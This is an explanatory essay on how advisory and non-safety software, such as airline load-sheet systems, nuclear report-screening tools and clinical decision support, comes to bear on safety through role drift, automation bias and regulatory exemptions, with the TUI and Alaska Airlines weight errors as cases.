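# How software classified as non-safety comes to play safety-critical roles

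## What is non-safety software, and how can it still cause harm?

Industries where accidents can kill people sort their software into classes. Programs that steer an aircraft, shut down a reactor or run a patient's infusion pump must pass demanding reviews before use. Reviews are far lighter for most other software in the same organisations, such as booking systems, maintenance planners, databases and tools that make recommendations to staff. Regulators and engineers accept this because they expect failures in this software to hurt nobody, or expect a person to catch them first. They commonly call it non-safety software, but some of it influences decisions on which people's lives depend.

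A small, well-documented case is a TUI Airways flight from Birmingham to Palma de Mallorca on 21 July 2020. The airline had upgraded its reservation system around the time the pandemic halted its flights, and the new version checked in 38 women as children because they had chosen the title "Miss". Airlines normally add up standard weights instead of weighing passengers, and the system entered each of these women at a child's 35 kg instead of an adult woman's 69 kg. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the Boeing 737 took off 1,244 kg heavier than its load sheet stated, according to Fear of Landing's *Weight and Balance* (2021).

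The load sheet lists the weight of the aircraft, crew, fuel, passengers, baggage and cargo. Pilots use the total to work out the thrust setting and the speeds at which to commit to the take-off, raise the nose and climb away. They rarely use full power, because a lower setting reduces engine wear. A title picked from a menu on a web page therefore indirectly affected the thrust setting. The programmers had worked in a country where the equivalent of "Miss" is a title for girls. In training meetings in February 2020, staff compared the available titles with the industry's standard list, but the records contain no discussion of what the titles were used for beyond being displayed on the screen.

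TUI already knew about the fault. On 10 July, the first day of flying with the new system, a dispatcher noticed a woman listed as a child, and staff then found two more on the same flight. The airline had two teams check the next day's bookings every afternoon and evening, and asked check-in staff to watch for the error. On Friday 17 July a software fix began changing "Miss" to "Ms" automatically for adults, but it worked only on passengers who had not yet checked in. The manual teams did not work that weekend. On Monday programmers modified the software again, and online check-in for Tuesday's flights opened early. Women who checked in as "Miss" were still recorded as children, and three flights left the UK on Tuesday with wrong load sheets.

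The pilots were the last check, and they noticed that their load sheet was 1,606 kg lighter than the flight plan and showed 65 children where they expected 29. The captain found that odd but plausible, because travel rules were changing fast that month and passengers kept cancelling. As Georgilidakis (2021) explains in *INCIDENT*, the crew attributed smaller differences to taxi fuel and baggage. Comparing the load sheet with the flight plan had revealed the discrepancy, but the count of children seemed to explain it, and that count came from the same faulty system as the weight. A glance down the cabin would have been an independent check, one that can catch a tool's error because it does not rely on that tool's output.

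The formal rules might not have helped. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule on load documents, *CAT.POL.MAB.105 Mass and balance data and documentation*, requires an airline that computes them by machine to verify that the output stays within the aircraft's limits, and both the loading supervisor and the captain must sign. But the 737 was within its limits even at its true weight, so a load sheet could pass that test and still be wrong by more than a tonne. The accompanying guidance, *AMC1 CAT.POL.MAB.105(b) Mass and balance data and documentation*, calls for an integrity check at least every six months and a continuous check that the system takes in changed input data properly. The fault at TUI was eleven days old, so the six-monthly check could have missed it.

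The take-off was safe because the crew had cautiously assumed a five-knot tailwind, which calls for more thrust, and the air turned out to be calm. Their calculation used the wrong weight and gave a thrust setting of 88.3 percent (of a reference engine speed) and take-off speeds one knot too low. The correct weight called for 88.9 percent with the assumed tailwind, but only 88.2 percent in the actual calm air. LBC's *IT glitch causes ‘serious incident’ on Tui flight* quotes the AAIB's remark that thrust was "marginally less" than it should have been, which fits the comparison with 88.9 percent.

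Members of a mailing list for system-safety engineers disagreed about how dangerous the error was. One thought it could have caused a very serious accident. Another doubted this, since two adults can differ in weight by more than a standard adult and a standard child do. Lock (2021), in *Miss vs Ms*, replied that the error would have affected a smaller aircraft more. The sceptic's point applies only to random variation, which tends to cancel out over a full cabin, because a fault that shifts every affected passenger's estimated weight in the same direction adds up instead.

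A larger error of the same kind did damage aircraft. On 26 January 2023, an update to a take-off calculation tool sent Alaska Airlines crews weights that were 20,000 to 30,000 pounds too low, seven to eleven times TUI's error. AviationPros' *After Alaska Airlines Planes Bump Runway, a Scramble to ‘Pull the Plug'* recounts how two Boeing 737s scraped their tails on the runway at Seattle six minutes apart. Thirty flights left with wrong data that morning. Several other crews thought the weights looked wrong and called the dispatchers. The airline and the pilots' union each concluded that both aircraft had taken off well within safety limits, so this incident, like TUI's, is evidence of a reduced safety margin, not a near-disaster.

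### Roles and labels

A tool has a *safety-critical role* when its error can lead to serious harm unless something else reliably catches it. The role depends on how people use the program, so the same spreadsheet can have such a role in one office but not in another. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) says that health IT in hospitals "supports a safety-critical system", whatever the software itself is called. The engineering discipline for such systems is old and well developed, but Wears and Leveson observe in *Safeware* that health IT developers do not commonly use it.

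*Non-safety software* is software that the applicable rules exempt from the checks required of safety systems, whatever its real effect. It can still have a safety-critical role, because that role depends on what happens when the software goes wrong, not on its legal or engineering status.

An *advisory tool* is software whose output is officially a recommendation that a person is free to reject. In practice, a nurse or a controller may lack the time or information to overrule it, or may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough independent checking.

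*Role drift* is a change in what depends on a tool while its classification stays the same. Suppose an oil platform installs software that gathers data from its equipment and advises engineers on the equipment's condition. After some good years, the operator cites that data as a reason to test the equipment less often. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, identify the risk that dangerous faults then stay hidden for longer. The code hasn't changed, but more now depends on the software being right, because the tests that used to catch whatever it missed have become rarer.

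Something similar may lie behind the TUI case. A retired pilot commenting on Fear of Landing's account pointed out that passengers once queued at a desk, where an experienced agent would see at once whether a "Miss" was a child. Online check-in removed that check. If that is right, the title field became more important to flight safety when passengers began checking in from home, years before anyone wrote the faulty upgrade. This is the commenter's explanation, not a finding of the investigators, but it fits the sequence of events. A dispatcher caught the error on 10 July by noticing a particular passenger, while the crew on 21 July had only the totals.

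### What the label decides

A *classification line* is the legal or engineering test that determines which checks a piece of software must pass. It most visibly affects review before use. The law firm Haynes Boone notes in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that, in the United States, software outside the legal definition of a medical device need not meet the pre-market and post-market requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A draft circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *AC 120-76E*, likewise requires no specific authorisation for cockpit applications whose failure would have no safety effect.

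Testing also depends on the label. Under *Classification and Safety-Criticality*, a chapter of NASA's software handbook, a program's class and whether it is found to be safety-critical together determine the minimum engineering requirements its developers must meet. In the offshore oil industry, Markussen and colleagues found strict standards for systems that shut a process down, but few established standards of any kind for advisory and planning systems. Stricter requirements do not guarantee adequate testing, though. Airlines must run accuracy tests on the applications that compute take-off performance and aircraft balance, but the European regulator, EASA, warned in *Conduct of Accuracy Tests for Type B Electronic Flight Bag Application* (2024) that their test methods are not always adequate.

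Control of changes may matter more than either. TUI's trouble began with an upgrade, and Alaska's tail strikes began with a 2023 update. Testers had tried out that update over an extended period but missed the bug because it appeared only when many aircraft used the tool at once. In April 2024, Alaska stopped all its flights for about an hour after a problem during another upgrade, to the system that calculates weight and balance, according to OPB's *Alaska Airlines briefly grounds flights due to technical issue* (2024). A change to software with a safety classification normally reopens some of the original review, but the owner of software without one decides how thoroughly to check a change.

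The label also affects which incidents must be reported. Makers of medical devices in the US must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but makers of software outside the device definition have no such duty. The TUI error became public because aviation rules require a report when an aircraft flies with a wrong weight. A hospital program that nudges a doctor towards the wrong drug may leave no comparable record. Exempt software therefore tends to have few recorded harms, which people can mistake for evidence that it is safe.

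Markussen and colleagues expect that the burden of proof will keep AI out of dedicated safety systems on oil platforms for some time, while the threshold for using it in advisory and planning tools is much lower. The least proven software is therefore used first where there are the fewest checks, which is sensible as long as it really can't cause harm there.

### Where to draw the line

American medical regulation starts from the maker's stated purpose. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, covers software that gives health workers patient-specific information or recommendations. Such software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The maker must not intend it to analyse medical images or signals; it must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies; it must support a health professional;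 and it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that "it is not the intent" that he or she rely primarily on the software. The last criterion concerns how much the maker intends professionals to rely on the software, not how much a tired doctor on a night shift actually does, which the maker may never measure.

US nuclear regulation classifies equipment using the plant's safety analysis, the engineering case that the reactor will survive a specified set of accidents. Equipment is "safety-related" if the analysis relies on it during and after those accidents to keep the coolant in, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to limit a release of radiation. This concrete test reserves the strictest requirements for the pumps, valves and circuits that would have to act in an emergency. Software that helps staff sort the plant's written reports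 of possible problems has none of these functions, so it counts as non-safety, even though a badly sorted report could leave one of those pumps broken.

In aviation, classification depends on how bad a failure would be. The CAA applies this test to the applications that pilots run on an electronic flight bag, usually a tablet. Under the CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.141(b) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)*, an application is type A if no failure could affect safety and type B if the worst effect is minor; anything more severe cannot count as a flight-bag application. The CAA's *AMC3 CAT.GEN.MPA.141(b) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)* puts tools that calculate take-off speeds, thrust settings and aircraft balance in type B. In 2004 a Boeing 747 crashed on take-off at Halifax, Canada, after its crew had calculated the wrong speeds and thrust on such a device, according to *Electronic Flight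 Bag (EFB)* on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference. These tools can still be type B because the assessment takes account of crew procedures and training that would soften a failure. A "minor" rating can therefore rest on the assumption that pilots will catch bad numbers, and if they gradually stop doing so, the rating stays the same until someone reopens the assessment. The scheme does not cover programs that ground crews use.

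Some organizations define safety-related systems more broadly. Markussen and colleagues wrote their report at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies industrial equipment, for Norway's offshore safety regulator. They use "safety-related systems" to cover advisory, planning and condition-monitoring systems as well as control systems and the safety systems proper. (The phrase is much narrower in US nuclear regulation.) They include all of these because wrong information from any of them can lead to a wrong operational decision, which can lead to an accident. DNV still distinguishes between systems within this broad category by requiring evidence in proportion to how critical each one is. A planning tool therefore needs less evidence than an emergency shutdown system, but someone still has to check whether it could affect safety.

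The older version of NASA's handbook cited here shows how awkward the narrower approach can get. Any software NASA finds safety-critical must be in Class D or above. Payroll and travel systems are lower, in Class F, yet according to that class's definition, a defect "may affect mission objectives or system safety".

### What role drift is not

Role drift is different from misclassification. A program is misclassified if it already had a safety-critical role when it went into service and the people who classified it overlooked this. A better review at the time could have caught the mistake. In TUI's new system, for example, the link from title to weight existed from the first flight, and a question in a training meeting could have exposed it. With role drift, the original classification may have been correct. Even a better review at the start would miss the dependence because it has not formed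 yet, so someone has to look again later to find it.

Role drift also differs from model degradation, which Markussen and colleagues describe as what happens when the conditions under which an algorithm was trained gradually change. A degraded tool becomes less accurate, and the remedy is to measure its performance and retrain it. Role drift can happen even when a tool's accuracy stays the same or improves. An Alaska captain told reporters that the take-off data is right "99.8% of the time", which is a good reason to trust the data but might also lead a pilot to stop checking it carefully. Detecting that change would require monitoring how pilots check the data, because monitoring its accuracy would not reveal a problem.

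Deliberate misuse, finally, involves someone who intends to cause harm or break a rule. DNV's list of causes has a separate entry for malicious actions such as hacking and sabotage, and defences against them include firewalls and access controls. Role drift can happen without any such intent. The airline that moves check-in online and the platform operator that lengthens a test interval both have ordinary, defensible reasons, and each may be following every rule that applies to the software.

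## How does an advisory tool come to decide?

An advisory tool decides an outcome once nobody in practice overturns its recommendations. This can happen without new code or anyone choosing it, and it can greatly affect safety.

A condition report is a nuclear plant's written record of a possible problem. Someone has to screen each report for seriousness, and parts of the industry have moved this job in stages from people to software. Suppose a plant's staff write 100 serious reports a year, and the screening tool wrongly marks 5 of them as minor. Human reviewers then check the reports marked minor. If they catch 90% of the tool's misses, 0.5 serious reports a year get through, or one every two years. If they catch 40%, 3 a year get through, which is six times as many even though the tool has not changed.

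The number of serious reports that get through is N × m × (1 − c), where N is the number of serious reports, m is the share the tool misses, and c is the share of those misses that reviewers catch. Tests of the tool's accuracy measure m but not c. If reviewers catch only 40% of the misses, the tool's misses would have to fall from 5 a year to fewer than one to bring the number that get through back to 0.5 a year. Even if a new version halved the tool's misses, 1.5 reports a year would still get through, three times as many as at the start.

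The plant's managers would also be slow to notice. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that one overlooked report in 20 eventually leads to a failure that somebody traces back to it. Careful reviewers would then allow one such failure every 40 years, and careless ones would allow one about every seven. Managers could see several years pass without such a failure after the reviewers had stopped paying attention, and conclude that nothing was wrong.

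### Routes from advice to decision

Reviewers may check a tool's output less after finding it right hundreds of times, because they learn that checking is mostly wasted effort. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that a review aid with 95 percent accuracy may do the most damage after its users have learned to check less. He distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the tool raised no alarm. The plant's reviewers are mainly exposed to errors of omission, since they are looking through items that the tool has already labelled harmless.

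Managers can also remove the human check entirely. Once a tool has worked well for a while, a second reading of every report looks like duplicated work, and cutting it saves money in the next budget. In the example, c drops to zero and all 5 misses get through. The sociologist Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes a similar case that involved no advisory software. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA cut its safety staff even as it flew more often, and handed more of the oversight to contractors. Sometimes people remove a check without knowing it is one, as may have happened when airlines moved check-in online and lost the agent at the desk.

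A recommendation becomes more like a decision when a second system takes it in as data, because often only the first reader is free to reject it. An engineer who sees that a tool suggests "minor" can disagree, but a scheduling program that takes in the same word will put the repair off until next year. TUI's pilots received the wrong weights only as part of a total, which they could not easily break down.

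Passing outputs along also weakens checks that look independent. If two reviewers at the plant work separately and each catches 90% of the misses, only 0.05 reports a year get through. If the second reads only the first's summary, the figure stays close to 0.5. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and an adversarial format, but Vaughan found that senior officials and outside specialists depended on the project groups for engineering analysis. The review ended up ratifying decisions it was supposed to challenge.

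Using a tool for a new purpose can make its mistakes more harmful. If a tool that ranks reports for a weekly meeting ranks one too low, the report is discussed a few days late, which does little harm. If managers start using the same ranking to choose which repairs can wait for a year, the same mistake leaves a pump broken for that year. The tool's accuracy figure is still correct, but it describes the earlier use. NASA similarly declared the space shuttle "operational" after its fourth test flight, then tried to run an experimental craft to a schedule.

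An upgrade can change how a tool behaves without changing its name, contract or classification. Reviewers who know the tool check most carefully where it tends to go wrong. After an upgrade it may make fewer mistakes on average, but those that remain may be of a kind nobody has learned to look for, so reviewers can end up catching a smaller share of them. Testing before release can also miss faults, as Alaska Airlines' faulty 2023 update showed.

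Finally, staff can lose the skill to work without the tool. Unlike a careless reviewer, who can start checking again after a scare, one who has only ever confirmed a machine's sorting may not know what a serious report looks like. The loss of skill also reinforces the other routes, because manual review becomes slower and worse as people get out of practice, which makes the case for abolishing it look stronger.

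Makers have an incentive to keep a product in a lightly regulated class, because an exempt product reaches customers sooner and costs less to change. Where the class depends on the maker's stated purpose, one easy way to stay exempt is to say the software "supports" a decision, even when it could equally be said to make that decision. Another is to add a confirmation button. A program that could file a report by itself suggests a category instead, and an employee clicks to accept it. The employee is then formally in charge of the decision, even if they spend only two seconds on it.

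This can happen without bad faith. A maker may sincerely expect users to think before they click, and the customer gains too, since an advisory label spares its engineers a review. But both have a reason not to measure c. A maker that found its users accepting nearly every suggestion, right or wrong, would have evidence against its own label.

### Why checks erode

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) tried to explain how checks erode among people who are all doing their jobs. He pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Workers look for ways to save effort and managers press for lower costs, so the many small variations in how people do a job add up to a steady movement towards the limit of safety. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only for as long as someone keeps them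 going.

Rasmussen's explanation of why nobody stops this is the part of his account that applies most directly to advisory tools. Hazardous industries build several defences in a row, so the loss of one has no immediate, visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on the shortcuts other people are taking in departments that person never sees. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge after several decisions that each made sense locally. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, passenger numbers ran over the limit, and managers under time pressure set the conditions in which the crew worked.

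If Rasmussen is right, people will review a tool's output less wherever review takes time and skipping it has no visible effect. He also expected people to use up any extra safety margin that designers gave them. On that view, a more accurate tool will improve the plant's safety by less than its accuracy figure implies, because reviewers will become less careful as the tool improves.

Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000 to a worn screw-and-nut mechanism in the tail of an MD-80. When the manufacturer launched the aircraft's predecessor in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985 and 1,000 by 1987, and further increases in 1991, 1994 and 1996 brought it to about 2,550. Some of these increases were side effects. For example, the airline greased the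 screw at every second "B check", a routine inspection, so when it spaced those inspections further apart in 1987, it also greased the screw less often.

A separate test measured how far the thread had worn, so it could have revealed a lack of grease. This test became less frequent over the same years as greasing did. Its interval grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, although the manufacturer had recommended 3,600. The regulator agreed to the longer test intervals, and Dekker found that nobody had broken a rule. Nobody was required to record the wear measurements over time, so the airline had no running record that might have shown a trend.

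On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators found no culprit in almost two years. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, attributes the accident to "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Applied to the plant, his idea suggests that the procedure will still describe a careful second reading long after reviewers have begun to skim, and that an auditor who relies on the procedure will conclude that the check is in place.

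Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger popularised her concept of the normalisation of deviance, which concerns how people interpret warnings. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, for years before Challenger, and foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for years before Columbia broke up in 2003. Engineers knew about both problems, but a flight with damage would be followed by one with less, which suggested that they had fixed the cause. Some incidents were so odd that a repeat seemed unlikely. Others happened so often that they came to look normal, and every safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was tolerable.

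A near miss may increase people's confidence in an advisory tool. For example, reviewers may find a serious report among those the tool rated minor, see that no harm resulted, and treat the error as one of the tool's known quirks. Vaughan also gives reason to doubt that a lapsed check will return just because someone orders it. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over all its safety bodies. NASA set up the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

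All three theorists worked backwards from disasters, which is a real weakness. Dekker, who is on their side, concedes that the holes in a system's defences are easy to find "once the rubble is strewn before one's feet" and hard to see before. Airlines extend maintenance intervals all the time, mostly without a crash, but no one writes books about the uneventful cases. If "drift" only means a run of small changes that ended badly, the term can't be used to predict anything. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) dismisses drift as "a mystifying construct" that disregards engineering design principles and the economic reasons for optimising.

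One reply is to simulate the theory, as *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* does. Its simulation starts from Rasmussen's forces and reproduces the movement towards the boundary under a variety of conditions. This shows that the theory is coherent, but a simulation built from Rasmussen's assumptions can hardly refute them. A better reply, at least for advisory tools, is that c can be measured before anything goes wrong. Psychologists and doctors have done this for decades by giving people advice known to be wrong and counting how often they take it.

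### How far people defer

Stein describes an early research programme in which pilots in cockpit simulators followed incorrect automated recommendations, including some that contradicted their own earlier assessments. Some pilots had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in the simulator. Staff's predictions of their own behaviour are therefore poor evidence of how they will act. Related experiments found that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable were less likely to miss such problems or to follow incorrect recommendations, but requiring people to comply with a procedure did not have this effect. Training reduced the bias, especially when it included deliberate failures of the automation, but did not remove it.

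Most of the later data on how automated advice affects people's decisions come from medicine. Stein reports that in controlled studies of decision support, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In one study, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 percent when they used a program that the researchers had rigged to be wrong.

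Radiologists rated mammograms far less accurately when they were given wrong suggestions, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

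Language models may also make wrong advice more persuasive because they write fluently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

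The averages understate the effect in the flawed cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the whole 11.6-point gap came from the other three, where it averaged about 23 points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% did so, which suggests an even larger effect on doctors who read the wrong answer. GPT-4o's age matters little here, because the researchers chose the errors. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the trial measured how doctors respond to those that remain.

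The trial had no group without AI, so it could not test whether flawed advice is worse than none, but other experiments have. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Stein cites a randomised study across 13 American states in which accurate AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. These results are a problem for any classification rule that relies on professionals to review the basis of a recommendation, including the FDA's. The FDA has itself cited automation bias in deciding where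 to draw the line.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to ordinary work. The planted error rates, 30% in the later mammograms and 50% in the Pakistani cases, are far above what a hospital would tolerate in a product. Frequent errors give people more chances to grow suspicious, so rare ones might be easier to miss. On the other hand, doctors may take more care with real patients than with fictitious ones.

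The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, run in real clinics, compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and they showed no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is reassuring, because it suggests those doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. But a bulk comparison of notes is not designed to show whether a doctor would catch the occasional bad assessment, which is what matters for c.

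### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the live image. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

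A drop of a fifth within three months is startling, but Zhou gives several reasons for caution. The study was observational. Earlier and later patients differed in sex and in the use of sedation, and although the researchers adjusted for measured differences, others may remain. Chance alone may not have determined which later patients were examined without AI. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

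A later prospective trial, by contrast, found no significant loss of skill after doctors had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, it changed little, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had significantly gained or lost skill since the start.

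The Norwegian study has the stronger design of the two, and its result is precise enough to be useful. For experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp, whereas the Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Because the measures differ, the two results don't clearly contradict each other. The Norwegian result is also only partly reassuring, because the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case they had no reason to lose their skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

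For beginners the effect may even be positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI detection later scored better on quality measures, though they compared only six doctors. So rapid loss of skill is possible but unproven. None of these studies tested the case of most concern for role drift, in which a workforce that has relied on a tool for many years has to manage without it.

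### When people ignore the advice

People also often disregard advice from machines. Doctors dismiss most drug-interaction warnings from hospital prescribing systems, largely because most of the warnings make no difference to the patient at hand. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

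Doctors have shown the same resistance to advice from language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases, and half of the doctors had a language model to help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the result as a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

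That trial and the Pakistani one both gave doctors a chatbot of the same generation and a handful of written cases, yet their results seem to conflict. Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training and received finished recommendations, while the Americans had to question the tool themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had AI training. If so, doctors who have learned to use good advice are also more exposed to bad advice, a drawback of training that its advocates seldom mention.

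Expertise also affects how much people rely on a tool. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that everyone defers more as an answer becomes harder to verify. People are therefore most likely to defer when the tool has usually been right, they have no firm view, and checking would take real work. They override a tool when it often interrupts them for little reason or when they had already made up their minds.

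People can override most of a tool's warnings and still depend on it. A doctor who dismisses nine warnings in ten may still take the absence of a warning as a sign that a prescription is safe. An organisation may also have changed its procedures on the assumption that staff heed the warnings. For example, a hospital might stop having a pharmacist read every prescription because the computer now checks for drug interactions. If its doctors dismiss the computer's warnings by habit, patients lose the pharmacist's check and the software does not replace it.

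Most of the experiments involve decisions that take seconds or minutes. Screening documents at a nuclear plant or a regulator's office takes longer, and Stein argues that the extra time helps because several people may read the same file and have to write down their reasons. But he also expects slow work to create problems. Over months, reviewers get used to a reliable tool. The files are too long to read in full, so reviewers are tempted to rely on a summary, and each can assume that a colleague has looked at the original. Written reasons help only if the reviewer did the reasoning, and a reviewer can now paste in the tool's. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is still limited.

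## When is clinical decision support a medical device?

In the United States, clinical decision support software is not legally a medical device if it meets four conditions. The main one is that its maker designs it so that health workers can review the basis of each recommendation. The FDA does not review software that meets all four. The European Union has no such exemption, and its rule for software depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

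### The 2016 exclusion

The FDA has long regulated software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), software companies feared that the agency might be starting a broad programme to regulate stand-alone medical software, and they pressed Congress for clarification. Congress responded with section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016.

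The Act removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device by adding section 520(o) to the main US statute on food, drugs and devices. Four are fairly uncontroversial: administrative systems such as billing and scheduling, wellness apps, electronic patient records, and programs that only store, transfer or display results. People still argue about the fifth, clinical decision support (section 520(o)(1)(E)), because its purpose is to influence what happens to a patient.

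Congress kept some control over the excluded software. The health secretary can bring a function back under device law by finding, after notice and public comment, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Act also requires a report every two years on the excluded software's effects on health, such as the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024). Both measures depend on evidence of harm, but makers of excluded software have no duty to report it.

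### The four criteria

Decision support software must meet all four criteria to be excluded from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's January 2026 guidance gives dozens of examples, and the most instructive are pairs of similar products in which one is a device and the other is not.

The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, signals or patterns. A program can meet it by listing follow-up options based on a radiologist's written finding of low bone density, but not if it analyses the scan. The frequency of measurement also matters. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, five successive intervals between heartbeats count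 as a pattern even though they are already in the patient's record.

Under the second criterion, the software must work from medical information whose relevance to care rests on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies. For example, a program meets this criterion if it lists the approved drugs after a doctor enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for a particular lung cancer mutation. A program that reads the patient's file of genetic variants directly and recommends treatments does not. It also fails the first criterion, because the FDA treats a genetic sequence as a pattern. Among the guidance's 32 examples of regulated software, every product that fails the second criterion also fails the first.

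The third criterion requires the software to support a health professional or give one recommendations. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, meets it. A calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take does not, because its user is the patient. An alarm that warns a nurse of possible sepsis also fails, because the FDA considers the alarm a specific diagnosis or instruction.

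The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation. The FDA imagines a program that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It passes because the maker supplies the full study reports, explains how it chose them, summarises the strength of each and points out which best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments fails because it lacks the full reports and the doctor can't tell which studies match the patient. In both cases the decision is not urgent, and the FDA assumes the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies.

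### Review as a legal test

The two programs differ only in what their makers disclose. The chemotherapy program's status does not depend on whether any oncologist ever opens one of the studies. The statute treats the chance to review a recommendation as a safeguard against relying primarily on it, which assumes that people who can check advice will not rely on it too much.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the criterion by stating the product's purpose, its intended users and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should flag any relevant information that is missing or unexpected, such as a corrupted test result.

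A careless or overworked doctor can ignore the explanation, and the test offers no way to find out how many do. The FDA writes that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such testing could show that doctors understand the explanation when asked to read it. It is much less likely to show whether they still read it after the tool has been right 300 times in a row. In the earlier formula, c is the share of a tool's misses that reviewers catch. The fourth criterion is meant to create conditions in which c could be high, but it doesn't require anyone to measure c.

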